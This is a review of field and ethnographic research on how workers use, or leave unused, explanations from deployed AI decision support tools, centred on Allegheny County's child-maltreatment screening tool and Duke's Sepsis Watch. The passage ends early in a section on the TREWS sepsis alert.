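# Field and ethnographic studies of explanation in deployed AI decision support

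## How a decision tool enters a case, and what counts as an explanation

A decision support tool is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools to flag patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, employment offices to pick out jobseekers likely to stay out of work, and child-welfare agencies to sort reports of maltreatment. Many of the newer tools rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. The person using the tool usually cannot see how the program produced its output. A large research effort, often called explainable AI, tries to provide that explanation.

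Most research on AI explanations tests them in experiments. A smaller group of researchers observes people at work with deployed tools, meaning tools used on real cases with real consequences. They study what happens to an explanation when the worker has a queue of cases, colleagues nearby and a decision that somebody may question later. In this work, "explanation" means anything offered as a reason for a tool's output, whether the software displays it or a person supplies it.

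The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has drawn much of this attention. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe it as the first automated model of its kind in child protection. Two of the three disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. The county has published so much about the tool's screens, thresholds and variables that a reader can follow a single report through the system almost click by click.

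### One report in Allegheny County

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a pupil who keeps coming to school hungry and unwashed. State staff classify the report before the county does anything with it. If the teacher had alleged abuse as state law defines it, the county would have to investigate. Neglect, truancy and parental drug use fall into another legal category, in which county staff have discretion to screen the report in for investigation or screen it out and close it. The tool can affect the decision only for reports in this category, which made up about 82 percent of reports in the period after the tool was introduced, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, likewise reports that allegations of abuse or severe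 neglect go to investigation whatever the model's output.

A call screener writes down what the teacher saw, works out who lives in the household and looks those people up in the county's data warehouse, which links child-welfare records with records from the jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and other agencies. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes, and as few as four screeners are on duty on a weekend evening and as many as fifteen on a weekday afternoon.

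When the record is complete, the screener clicks once and the software returns a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff must generate the score before they finalise a decision. The software scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score. Some reports get no score (roughly one in ten in April 2017) because the county holds nothing beyond basic demographic data on anyone involved.

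The score ranks children by the predicted chance that a court will order their removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It does not estimate whether the teacher is right. Each step on the scale holds five percent of the children scored, so a 20 means the child is in the top five percent. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in test data for the tool's second version, about 55 percent of reports with a score of 20 ended in a removal within two years.

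What appears on the screen depends on the score and on the children's ages. Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in a research summary of April 2024, set out these rules:

| Highest score and ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Screen in |
| 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Screen out |
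| Any other combination | The number | None |

The 2019 design showed the score on a horizontal bar shaded from green at 1 to red at 20. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that, under that year's rules, 24 percent of reports met the high-risk protocol, 4 percent met a narrower version of the low-risk protocol, and staff decided the remaining 72 percent with no default. Only 15 percent of children's scores fall in the top three steps of the scale. The high-risk share of reports is larger, presumably because the screen takes the highest score in each household.

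The screener now recommends screening the report in or out, and is free to disagree with the score. The recommendation goes to a supervisor along with the score and the case report. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched this process in the county's office. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) describes how the supervisor can accept the recommendation, reject it, or send the report back so that the screener can find out more, for instance by calling the teacher again. To screen out a report with a placement score of 18 or more, the supervisor has to take an extra step called an override, a term that generally means any decision that goes against a tool's recommendation. Allegheny's 2019 rules required a written justification for this kind of override, and the county documents and reviews such decisions. Supervisors override the defaults regularly.

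If the report goes forward, an investigator visits the family but never sees the score. Any explanation of the score would therefore reach only the screener, the supervisor and whoever reviews the overrides.

### What the screen leaves out

Kawakami and colleagues describe an interface that shows workers a score or a message about a mandatory decision, and nothing else, so workers see no reasons for either. The message replaces the score in the reports where the county's recommendation is strongest, which leaves workers with less information than usual. A supervisor who departs from a high-risk default must write down why, although the screen gives no reasons for that default.

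The model is simple enough to explain. For the second version, the developers tried several methods and chose LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak predictors and gives each of the rest a fixed weight. It kept 126 of 451 variables, including the number of earlier reports about the child in the past year, the months a parent has spent in the county jail and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the birth. Because the model is essentially a weighted sum, software could list the items that added most to a particular score. The county published the variable list in 2019 and offered the weights on request.

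The people using the tool knew much less. Kawakami and colleagues found that the county gave workers minimal information about the model because its designers and administrators feared that staff who understood it would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. One call screener asked the researchers which features the tool used, although that information was publicly available online.

The model has changed several times. The first version also predicted whether a family that the county had screened out would be reported again. The developers dropped that prediction in late 2018, partly because parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other could produce high scores. The second version added the type of allegation as an input, but only as a broad category such as "Neglect". What the teacher said on the phone, and how she knew it, remained outside information, meaning facts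 about the case that the worker has but the model lacks.

A third version of the tool followed in July 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still described it as the most recent in April 2024. In late October 2026, Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presented the tool as in use but gave no version number. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This is looser than the developers' account, which says they trained the model to predict removal by a court. Removal is a stand-in for harm, so a worker who reads the score as the likelihood of harm itself has misunderstood it.

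The county seems to regard the lack of information as a problem. Its April 2024 summary listed plans for a training module on the science behind the tool, feedback to screeners about their overrides, and possibly several scores for different outcomes instead of one. The plans did not include a list of the factors behind each score.

### Four things called explanations

Computer scientists usually use "explanation" to mean the factors behind one output. For the teacher's report, the screen might list three earlier reports and a parent's recent jail term as factors that raised the score. An explanation could also be interactive. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that she would like to remove items from the calculation and see the family's score without them. Both kinds of explanation account for the score, but they don't show whether the jail term puts this child in danger.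 The worker still has to determine that some other way.

General information about the model covers what it predicts, which records it draws on, and how often it errs and for whom. It is the same for every case, and workers get it from training sessions and manuals, if at all. How much they retain is hard to establish. In a survey of Allegheny screeners in early 2017, 94 percent said they understood what the score predicts and 89 percent said they understood the content of the data sources, according to the county's FAQ. A few years later, Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the screeners and supervisors they met knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. Turnover may explain part of the gap, since five of the nine screeners in the later study had joined after the tool was in place. But the observational finding deserves more weight, because the survey asked people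 to grade their own understanding, which is easy to overstate on a form.

Some tools show the text behind an alert. Software that scans clinical notes can display the sentence that led it to flag a patient, or link to the guideline that the alert applies. The worker can check the sentence against the rest of the record without knowing anything about the model. The Allegheny tool has no such text to show because its inputs are coded fields and dates.

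Workers also get explanations from colleagues. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that when a report scores 19 and nothing on the page seems to warrant it, people in the office stop and briefly discuss it. No designer planned this kind of explanation, and it may well be wrong about the model, but it can draw on the phone call, memories of the family and how the tool has behaved before. Where the screen offers no reasons, it may be the only explanation a worker hears.

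That situation is common, because many deployed tools show a score and no reasons. Allegheny County's 2024 summary names Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado as users of similar systems. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied one in Colorado that also gave workers a score from 1 to 20. They credit its good results partly to workers having a clear idea of the model's inputs, though this general knowledge doesn't explain any individual score.

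In field studies, "non-use" means that workers left an available explanation unopened, unread or undiscussed. The term makes sense only if they had an explanation to use. A screener who never considers the reasons behind a score may be ignoring an explanation display (the part of the screen that shows reasons or details) or may never have had one.

### In the laboratory and at work

In the usual laboratory experiment, participants, often recruited through an online platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, see a series of cases with a model's prediction for each. A randomly chosen group also sees an explanation. The cases are invented or come from old files with known outcomes, so the experimenter can measure appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow the tool when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Because nothing else differs between the groups, the experimenter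 can attribute any gap in their performance to the explanation, which field researchers can rarely do.

The drawback of an experiment is that the experimenter settles in advance several things that a workplace leaves open. Participants attend to the explanation because attending to the screen is their task. They have no colleague to ask, and nobody will demand to know a year later, after a child has been hurt, why they closed the case. Kawakami and colleagues also point out that in much of this research the model has all the relevant information that the participant has, and more, so outside information never enters the decision.

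Field researchers use several methods to study what experiments leave out. One is ethnography, in which a researcher observes people in their own setting for weeks or months, sometimes years, and records what they do as well as what they say about it. These records include the long stretches in which nobody mentions the tool.

Contextual inquiry is quicker and more focused. The researcher sits beside a worker, like an apprentice, and asks questions as the work goes on. Kawakami and colleagues used it in Allegheny with nine call screeners and two supervisors, and interviewed two more supervisors. They asked people to think aloud while deciding, and kept quiet while a screener was on the phone. The observations and interviews took about 37.5 hours over two visits. Of the 32 calls they watched, only 7 led to a recommendation made with the tool. The two supervisors they observed made 14 decisions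 in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes, even with a researcher present.

Recordings capture talk that no researcher prompted. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases and the cases' risk scores. Transcripts preserve the reasons people gave one another at the time, which they might tidy up in a later interview, but don't show what they read silently.

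Usage logs are the software's records of who opened which panel, when and for how long. They can establish whether anybody looked, which interviews often cannot. Before 2016, Allegheny County expected its screeners to review a family's records for every report, but according to Rittenhouse and colleagues it had no way to confirm that they had done so. Logs cannot show how a worker interpreted what was on a panel.

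A field experiment brings random assignment into the workplace. In the Colorado county, Grimon and Mills ran a trial with a sample of 4,681 that randomized whether the team reviewing a report could consult the score. The teams, of about five people each, met on weekday mornings and were free to ignore the tool. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they had access. The decisions concerned real families, and the researchers could later follow the children through hospital records. Because the trial varied only access to the score, it can show how the score affected decisions and children, but not whether displaying reasons would have added anything.

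### Forsythe and the migraine system

Anthropologists were studying computerised explanations well before the current wave of machine learning. In the early 1990s, Diana Forsythe joined a team of computer scientists and physicians building a system to explain migraine to people who have it. The team wanted to base its design on fieldwork, so it observed neurologists with their patients and interviewed people about living with the condition.

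*New Bottles, Old Wine* (Forsythe, 1996) is mostly about how little of what patients knew and worried about from living with migraine made it into a prototype system for explaining the condition. The system explained migraine as a neurologist would. Its designers had meant to give patients more power in the consulting room, but Forsythe argued that it might instead reinforce the doctor's authority, because the team had built the doctor's view of what needs explaining into the software and then treated it as neutral information.

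Unlike the Allegheny tool, the system in her case was a prototype, and it served patients rather than officials with decisions to make. But her way of examining an explanation applies to both. She asked whose questions it answered and who had chosen those questions. Researchers who study deployed tools still disagree about the answers. Some hold that explanations fail because they arrive at the wrong moment or address a question the worker does not have. Others hold that workers learn when to trust a tool by testing it and talking to colleagues, and that the reasons it displays add little. Still others hold that officials use explanations chiefly to manage their discretion and protect themselves from blame.

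## The view that explanations fail because they do not fit the work

When workers don't open an explanation, researchers who design workplace software tend to blame the explanation. A screener with a full queue may well want to know why a family scored 19. These researchers argue that she will look if the display answers the question she has at that moment, reaches her before she decides, and takes seconds to read. But many displays sit on a separate screen and list the model's variables under the model's own names. Their builders assume that she will notice she needs help and go looking for it. If she doesn't, that is only weak evidence that she doesn't want reasons.

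The argument grew out of experience in hospitals. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) wrote in *Unremarkable AI* that almost all clinical decision support tools of the previous 30 years had failed outside the laboratory, although many had worked well inside it. Clinicians rarely used them. Healthcare researchers who studied these failures blamed poor fit with clinicians' work and motives more than poor predictions. The project Yang and her colleagues then carried out is the founding example of the designers' view.

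### Predictions in the corner of a slide

The project was about the decision to implant a ventricular assist device, a pump that takes over part of a failing heart's work. For many patients who cannot have a transplant, the pump is the only chance of a longer life, but many die soon after the operation, so a prediction of how a particular patient would fare should be welcome.

Earlier fieldwork in three implant programmes suggested that clinicians would rarely see an explanation from a decision support tool. Physicians regarded most patients as textbook cases and saw no need for help. They made decisions on ward rounds, in hallways and in meetings, rarely at a computer. Nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators used the computers but did not decide who got an implanted pump. Physicians also trusted their colleagues' suggestions far more than a computer's.

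The researchers looked for a time when the decision-makers and a computer were in the same room, and found it in the weekly meeting where the whole team discusses candidates. They designed software to pull a patient's data from the electronic record and produce the slide for the meeting. They put a small line chart of the patient's predicted chance of survival in the slide's top right corner, along with the most likely causes of death.

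The idea came from earlier research on technology in the home, which used the term "unremarkable computing" for technology that fits a routine so well that people hardly notice it. Physicians who agreed with the chart could move past it. If they disagreed, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the senior physician might feel some pressure to explain the decision. A nurse with doubts could point to the chart instead of claiming to know better than a surgeon. Nurse practitioners and other mid-level staff liked the prospect of putting their case on a slide. They hesitated to contradict physicians, and some had gradually withdrawn from the decisions altogether.

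In a small field evaluation at three American hospitals, Yang and colleagues interviewed nine cardiologists and surgeons and eight mid-level staff for at least an hour each. Physicians presented the slide in decision meetings at two of the hospitals. None of the three hospitals allowed slides about patients under consideration, so the researchers created fictional patients from parts of past cases, and no working model produced the chart.

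Nobody the researchers interviewed objected to seeing predictions in the meeting, but a long, awkward silence followed every presentation. Clinicians said they could not judge a patient they had never met. Some concluded from the same survival estimate that a pump would be futile, and others that the patient needed one at once. The researchers could not tell whether clinicians would notice the chart when it mattered and ignore it otherwise. Their evidence better supports the modest claim that decision-makers will probably come across a prediction if it is on the meeting slide. Even that depends on the room, since most of the staff at one hospital sat too far from the screen to read it and worked from printouts.

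Another of the hospitals had already shown predictions in its meetings. Its cardiologists chose a model that had held up in five randomized trials, and a nurse practitioner typed in the data for every patient they discussed. The team stopped after a year, when two journal articles reported that the models they used were badly calibrated, meaning that the predicted chances did not match what happened to patients. The typing was a nuisance, as designers would expect. But the team abandoned the predictions largely because they were poor, even though they had appeared in the right place at the right time.

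The chart gave a prediction with little explanation, and clinicians wanted to know which factors drove the risk and which of those they could treat. "Is it age or something we cannot change?" one asked. A predictive model cannot settle this, because it finds factors that correlate with an outcome, whether or not they cause it. Umbrellas predict rain, as Yang and colleagues put it, but taking them away won't keep anyone dry. A well-placed explanation may therefore still leave the clinician's question unanswered, which is a problem for the designers' view.

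### Ten redesigns in Allegheny County

Because the Allegheny tool gives no reasons, its users are good people to ask what they would like to see. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?*, put ten design ideas to 12 screeners and supervisors there. They brought three ideas to the first visit and developed the other seven from what they heard and saw. Workers discussed most of the ideas with a sketch in front of them, and gave an opinion on how helpful seven of them would be:

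| Design | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Factors the tool used, beside factors it could not use | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Factors the worker may have missed, shown when worker and tool disagree | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Adding or removing items and recalculating the score | All 8 expected it to help |
| A probability curve drawn over the score | Mixed; most found the sketch unhelpful |
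| A warning that the case is unusual, with the unusual items listed | Better received than the curve |
| Outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 expected it to be at least somewhat useful |
| Feedback on the worker's own past decisions | 4 of 6 expected it to be at least somewhat helpful |

The probability curve fared worst. Some workers said they would read off the peak and ignore the rest of the curve, and one expected to end up more confused. They did recognise that missing records create uncertainty. One remembered a child who had been treated in another county for serious behavioural health problems. The tool had no record of the treatment and gave a low score, but staff had to screen the report in anyway. A warning about the missing record would have helped. But one supervisor saw no point in a tool that pointed out missing information she could find by reading the report.

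Most participants saw some use in similar past cases, but those who objected did so on principle. The paper takes its title from a supervisor who said that a neighbour's case has no bearing on what is going on in this house. Another worker feared that colleagues would expect similar families to end up the same way and so entrench old biases. Two workers wanted no feedback on their past decisions, partly because they feared managers would use it against them.

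Several people wanted more detail than the sketches offered. When one sketch listed a mother's fourth referral as a factor, a screener asked what was in the report, since all four referrals might concern the same incident or come from people who kept reporting each other out of spite. A supervisor wanted to know how heavily the model weighed public assistance. Another worker asked only for factors outside the usual ones, because screeners go through the family's records before they run the tool.

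The one design that everybody liked let workers change what went into the score, and much of its appeal had little to do with explanation. County rules require workers to include relatives who play no part in the child's life, even dead ones, and workers believed that including them distorted the score. One supervisor wondered how to weigh a father's jail term ten years ago against the productive life he leads now. The researchers had offered the design partly as a way to learn how the model behaves. Workers saw it as a way to correct the score with outside information, and suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change.

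A better display would also not resolve a disagreement about what the score should predict. All five workers who discussed the question agreed that the tool predicts a different kind of risk from the one they assess. Some of them think about a child's safety over the coming days or months, while the tool predicts removal within two years. Kawakami and colleagues accept that improving the screen may help less than it could until someone addresses this mismatch.

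### Displays that screeners could try

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, went further and built their displays. The researchers, who included Vaithianathan, one of the Allegheny tool's developers, worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar model. Screening teams there spend five to ten minutes on a report, mostly going over the details, and decide after a minute or two of discussion. In a practice session on old reports, the model gave them only a score, which they tended to disregard when it clashed with their intuition. One team wished it knew how the score was produced.

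The researchers mocked up five displays and asked for comments. They dropped a display of similar cases because screeners worried that judging one case by its similarity to another could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. Two displays gave general information: one ranked the factors that most affected the model's scores overall, and the other described past children who had received a given score. Screeners thought both were too much to take in while deciding but might be useful in training. A "sandbox", in which they could change a family's details and see how the score changed, seemed better suited to supervisors reviewing decisions. Screeners were most interested in the display that listed the factors that had raised or lowered the score in the current case.

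Thirteen screeners then tried four of the displays on up to seven reports each. The narratives came from real calls, but the researchers generated the data artificially to protect families. Screeners marked the list of case factors as helpful in 91.8 percent of 73 case analyses, the display about past children in 20.5 percent, the sandbox in 16.4 percent and the overall ranking in none. The list had an advantage because it opened by default, but that can hardly explain a gap this wide.

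Zytek and colleagues also improved the list with suggestions from its users. The first version showed more than 400 factors, many with almost no effect on the score, and the revised one showed ten unless the screener asked for more. The researchers changed "Child has siblings: false" to "child does not have siblings" and adopted the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", for items that raised or lowered the score.

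Terms such as "protective factors" fit the work well, but they can mislead. Screeners wanted information about the family, but the list described the model. One screener noticed that two missing dates of birth had lowered a score, and could not imagine how that would protect a child. The list may have accurately reflected a pattern the model had found in old records, but it made no sense under the heading "protective factors".

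It is unknown whether any of this led to better decisions, because the cases were artificial and had no outcomes to check against. Screeners may also have liked having their views confirmed. When the researchers asked what had made them trust the model more, the most common answer was that its score matched their own intuition.

### A hospital alert that was not yet live

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Between February and July 2024, the researchers used video calls to show them a desktop prototype that was not in live use. It predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will set off the hospital's existing early warning system.

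Each of two scenarios gave a correct prediction and two lists of three reasons for it, which the researchers had produced by different methods. In one scenario, one of the lists left out the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. This did not bother the clinicians much, because they would examine the patient anyway. Six of the 14 clinicians indicated that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in the patient's breathing, and found routine facts such as length of stay less useful. One senior nurse mentioned an explanation while describing a good alert, but then wondered whether anyone would want it.

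Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once staff have learned how far to trust it. That may be right, but it is a forecast, because none of the 14 participants had experience of an AI-driven decision support tool. Both predictions in the scenarios were correct, so the study did not test whether explanations help a clinician catch a wrong one, which is one of the main reasons a hospital would want them.

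*Testing machine learning (ML) based patient deterioration alerts in a clinical setting*, an undated abstract by Stewart, Rahman and colleagues, describes preparations for a field test of what appears to be the same tool. The team had finished consulting staff and testing the prototype, and was working on training and technical integration. A six-month pilot at QEII Hospital in Queensland would then examine clinicians' engagement, their decisions and patients' outcomes. The pilot as outlined would evaluate the tool as a whole, so it may not show what the explanations contribute.

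### Wanting an explanation and using one

The main objection to the designers' case is that workers' answers in an interview may not predict what they do on the job. It is easy, and polite, to say yes to more information when a researcher has brought sketches and set aside an hour, but the same person may not open the panel when calls are waiting.

The Colorado study gives this objection some support. In interviews, screeners said they would like "what-if" explanations and an account of the steps the model takes. When they could try both, they found the what-if sandbox helpful in about one analysis in six and the general account of the model in none. This was partly because they had hoped to learn what might reduce a child's risk, and the model had not been trained to identify causes. Still, the result is a reason to discount the Allegheny workers' unanimous approval of a drawing of something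 similar.

Workers may also read and like an explanation without changing much about how they work. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they worked through real past cases with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their own decisions and improved their opinion of the system, but did not appear to change how often they followed its advice.

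That count of agreement is incomplete because clinicians often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another. Sivaraman and colleagues also could not tell whether anyone had made better decisions, since the right treatment for sepsis is often unknowable at the time. Trials that add explanations to tools already in use can test this more directly.

Designers concede much of this. Kawakami and colleagues say they did not build interactive versions of their ten designs, and that someone would need to do so to distinguish workers' stated views from what they do in practice. One reply from designers is that better tests are hard to arrange. Yang and colleagues describe a circular problem in which clinicians would not seriously engage with a tool until trials had validated it, but a trial on patients required a design that already worked.

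The other reply is that some explanations belong outside the decision. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) sketched training exercises in which workers would decide old cases with the tool's help and get immediate feedback, or guess a score before seeing it. They also want designers to revise these materials after watching how people learn from them in real settings. This would explain the Colorado results, where screeners had no use for a general account of the model during a case but thought it might help in training. It also means that a screener might never open an explanation at work because she has already learned what she needed.

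The second reply is reasonable, but it makes the view difficult to refute. If designers can always say that an unread explanation was in the wrong place, evidence that people don't use explanations will never count against the view. Designers have to say beforehand what a better place would achieve.

### What the view predicts

If the designers are right, people should use explanations more when they are better placed. For example, if a county shortened reasons that had been on a separate page to a few lines and put them beside the score, more screeners should read them. Usage logs or an observer in the room could show whether they do. Measured rates of non-use can't test the view without such a comparison, because designers would also expect low use from a bad display. Yang and colleagues' version of the view also implies that people will pay most attention when they disagree with the tool.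 If workers ignored a short, relevant and well-timed explanation even then, the designers would struggle to explain why.

If this view is right, better placement should also improve decisions by bringing workers closer to appropriate reliance. This prediction could fail even if the first one held, because people can read a list of factors and feel surer of what they already thought. A prominent display can also spread a mistake. For a year, the heart-pump team showed predictions from a badly calibrated model in its meetings, to everyone with a say in the decision.

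## The view that testing and colleagues do more than explanations

Some researchers doubt that people need explanations from a decision support tool, though designers of workplace software assume that people would use a good one if it reached them at the right moment. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anybody knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilize mood without a settled account of why it helps. They also act every day on blood tests they could not explain, because they know roughly how often a test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and they trust the regulators who oversee the laboratory. On this view, a decision support tool should win acceptance the same way, through testing and through people who answer for it, and showing reasons beside each score would add little.

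The comparison with blood tests comes from the builders of Sepsis Watch, a tool that went live in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital, North Carolina, in November 2018. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they introduced the tool without explaining its scores. Most of them had worked on it, so they were judging their own project. One of them, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, had separate funding to study how the tool affected the work around it. The fieldwork consisted of 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation.

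### Why Duke's team did not explain the scores

Sepsis kills more patients in American hospitals than any other condition. At Duke, about one in five admitted patients developed it, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. Specialists who read the same record often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis. An earlier alert at Duke appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications.

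In 2016 a group of front-line physicians asked the hospital's innovation team for something better. The team used deep learning, a type of machine learning in which a many-layered network learns its own combinations of the data. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers used data from 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points. Every hour the model used each patient's past illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs to estimate the chance that the patient would meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours.

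The team left the scores unexplained for several reasons. Federal rules push hospitals to treat sepsis in one standard way regardless of its cause, so a doctor who accepts the diagnosis can choose the treatment without knowing what the score was based on. Doctors have no agreed definition of sepsis and only partly understand why it develops, which is why one team member called the human body "a black box". Users could not have followed the network's calculations. Physicians also thought that most failures came after detection, because the treatment protocol has dozens of steps to complete in six hours. Most of the software's functions therefore tracked treatment.

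The argument from standard treatment is limited, because a doctor who hears about a high score still has to decide whether the patient has sepsis. For that decision, it may matter a good deal whether the score came from signs of infection or from a flare-up of chronic lung disease, which one emergency doctor named as a typical cause of false alarms.

The team focused on testing and supervision instead. It checked the model against Duke's own records, then ran it silently for three months while four clinicians who had helped design the system watched how it behaved. At staff meetings, the team presented cases the model had caught and cases it had missed. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, set up a safety board, and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve. A committee of medical, nursing and technical leaders met every month to hear complaints and change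 the procedure. The developers had agreed that whoever built the system was responsible for it, and a 55-inch monitor in their office showed it running live.

The team also gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet based on medicine labels. It included accuracy figures, a warning against use in intensive care without further evaluation, and a statement that the model gives no rationale for a high score. Duke therefore provided general information about the model but had no reasons to give for a particular patient's score.

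### The nurse on the phone

Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, working in another part of the building, used the software on an iPad to watch the emergency department's patients. Emergency doctors never saw the software. A black card marked a patient who already met the criteria for sepsis, and a red card marked one at high risk. The nurse had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about each black or red card. Nurses could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment, but if the doctor agreed that it was sepsis, the nurse followed the treatment until it was complete.

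A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, reports that on an average day in the six-month pilot, 14 patients met the criteria and 7 were at high risk. At the threshold for a red card, the model was right about one patient in five, so a nurse who phoned about a red card was usually raising a false alarm.

The procedure also reversed the hospital's usual chain of command by having nurses call senior doctors they had never met to suggest a diagnosis. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) treat this as a form of breakage, in which a new system disrupts working relationships that somebody must repair before the system can work. At Duke, nurses did most of the repairs, and Elish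 and Watkins argue that such work usually goes unseen and undervalued.

Nurses learned to be tactful by avoiding shift changes, asking whether it was a good time, and grouping several patients into one call. They also began reading the patient's chart before they phoned, a step that nobody had designed. One nurse recited a typical call for Sandhu and colleagues, giving the patient's name and bed, his high-risk result, the cough that had brought him in, and the lactate test and antibiotics that the doctor had already ordered. The nurse then asked, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details were meant to show the doctor that the nurse had looked into the case before calling.

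When people rely on colleagues to explain a tool, some of the explanations will be wrong. Doctors sometimes asked why the software had flagged a patient who did not look septic. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, said in a WIRED article, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Others made up answers. One nurse wrongly believed that the software searched records for keywords. One doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The developers revised their training and documentation after hearing about the nurses' experience.

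Four months after the launch, Sandhu and colleagues began interviewing eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Four of the 15 had helped develop the programme, which may have made their answers more favourable. The nurses thought the model was accurate, and their trust had grown as they saw its predictions come true. The doctors were less positive. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without ever getting a call about them. Another noticed that ordering a blood culture, a test for infection, was reliably followed by a call an hour later. If that doctor was right about the cause, the warning reflected the doctor's own suspicion of infection, and mentioning the blood culture on the nurse's screen could have made the call unnecessary.

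The doctors' requests only partly support this view. Several wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the software had caught, which is a request for evidence. But some said they needed to know why and how the model had made its prediction.

Sendak and colleagues concede part of this. They conclude that a model's outputs need no explanation but that "clinical decisions do require explanations and justifications", and that getting from the outputs to the decisions takes a lot of work. The nurse's summary of the chart was also an explanation, but of the patient rather than the score. Sepsis Watch is therefore good evidence that doctors can manage without reasons from the software when a skilled person finds reasons for them, but much weaker evidence that they can manage without any reasons.

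The arrangement also caused delays. Nurses sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to phone, although sepsis at Duke set in about two hours after admission on average. Hao writes that the nurses settled on one call a day covering several patients, which is hard to reconcile with a score that covers the next four hours. Sandhu and colleagues mention grouped calls but not a daily schedule. They later dropped the requirement to phone when the doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

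### Whether patients did better

BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the registry entry for Duke's trial, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. The team's 2020 paper on the rollout, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, contained no data on clinical impact. In Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025), the developers say that since 2018 the system has raised compliance with SEP-1, the federal treatment protocol for sepsis, by 89 percent and reduced deaths, measured against the number doctors would expect for such patients, by 27 percent.

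The numbers are impressive, but they compare one period with another, and much else changed in hospitals after 2018, including the pandemic. The rise in compliance is also poor evidence that patients benefited. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies, all observational, and found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking compliance with lower mortality.

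Even if the fall in deaths is real, the model may not have caused it. According to Royer's (2020) summary of their report, Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' calls helped by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. One emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down, and thought the extra vigilance was probably good. *A Multimodal Sepsis Quality-Improvement Initiative*, by Alnababteh, Huang and colleagues, reports that readmissions and deaths also fell at a teaching hospital in Washington, D.C., after it introduced round-the-clock screening and a dedicated sepsis team. That study, of 4,102 patients, was another before-and-after comparison. If attentive staff produce most of the benefit, that would strengthen the claim about colleagues and weaken the one about validated models.

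### What clinicians wanted to know about TREWS

Duke's doctors dealt with the model only through the nurses, but clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States used a sepsis tool directly. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, was built into the electronic record and prompted the doctor to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at the hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. The interviewees came from the emergency department, intensive care and the general wards, and all had used the tool for at least six months.

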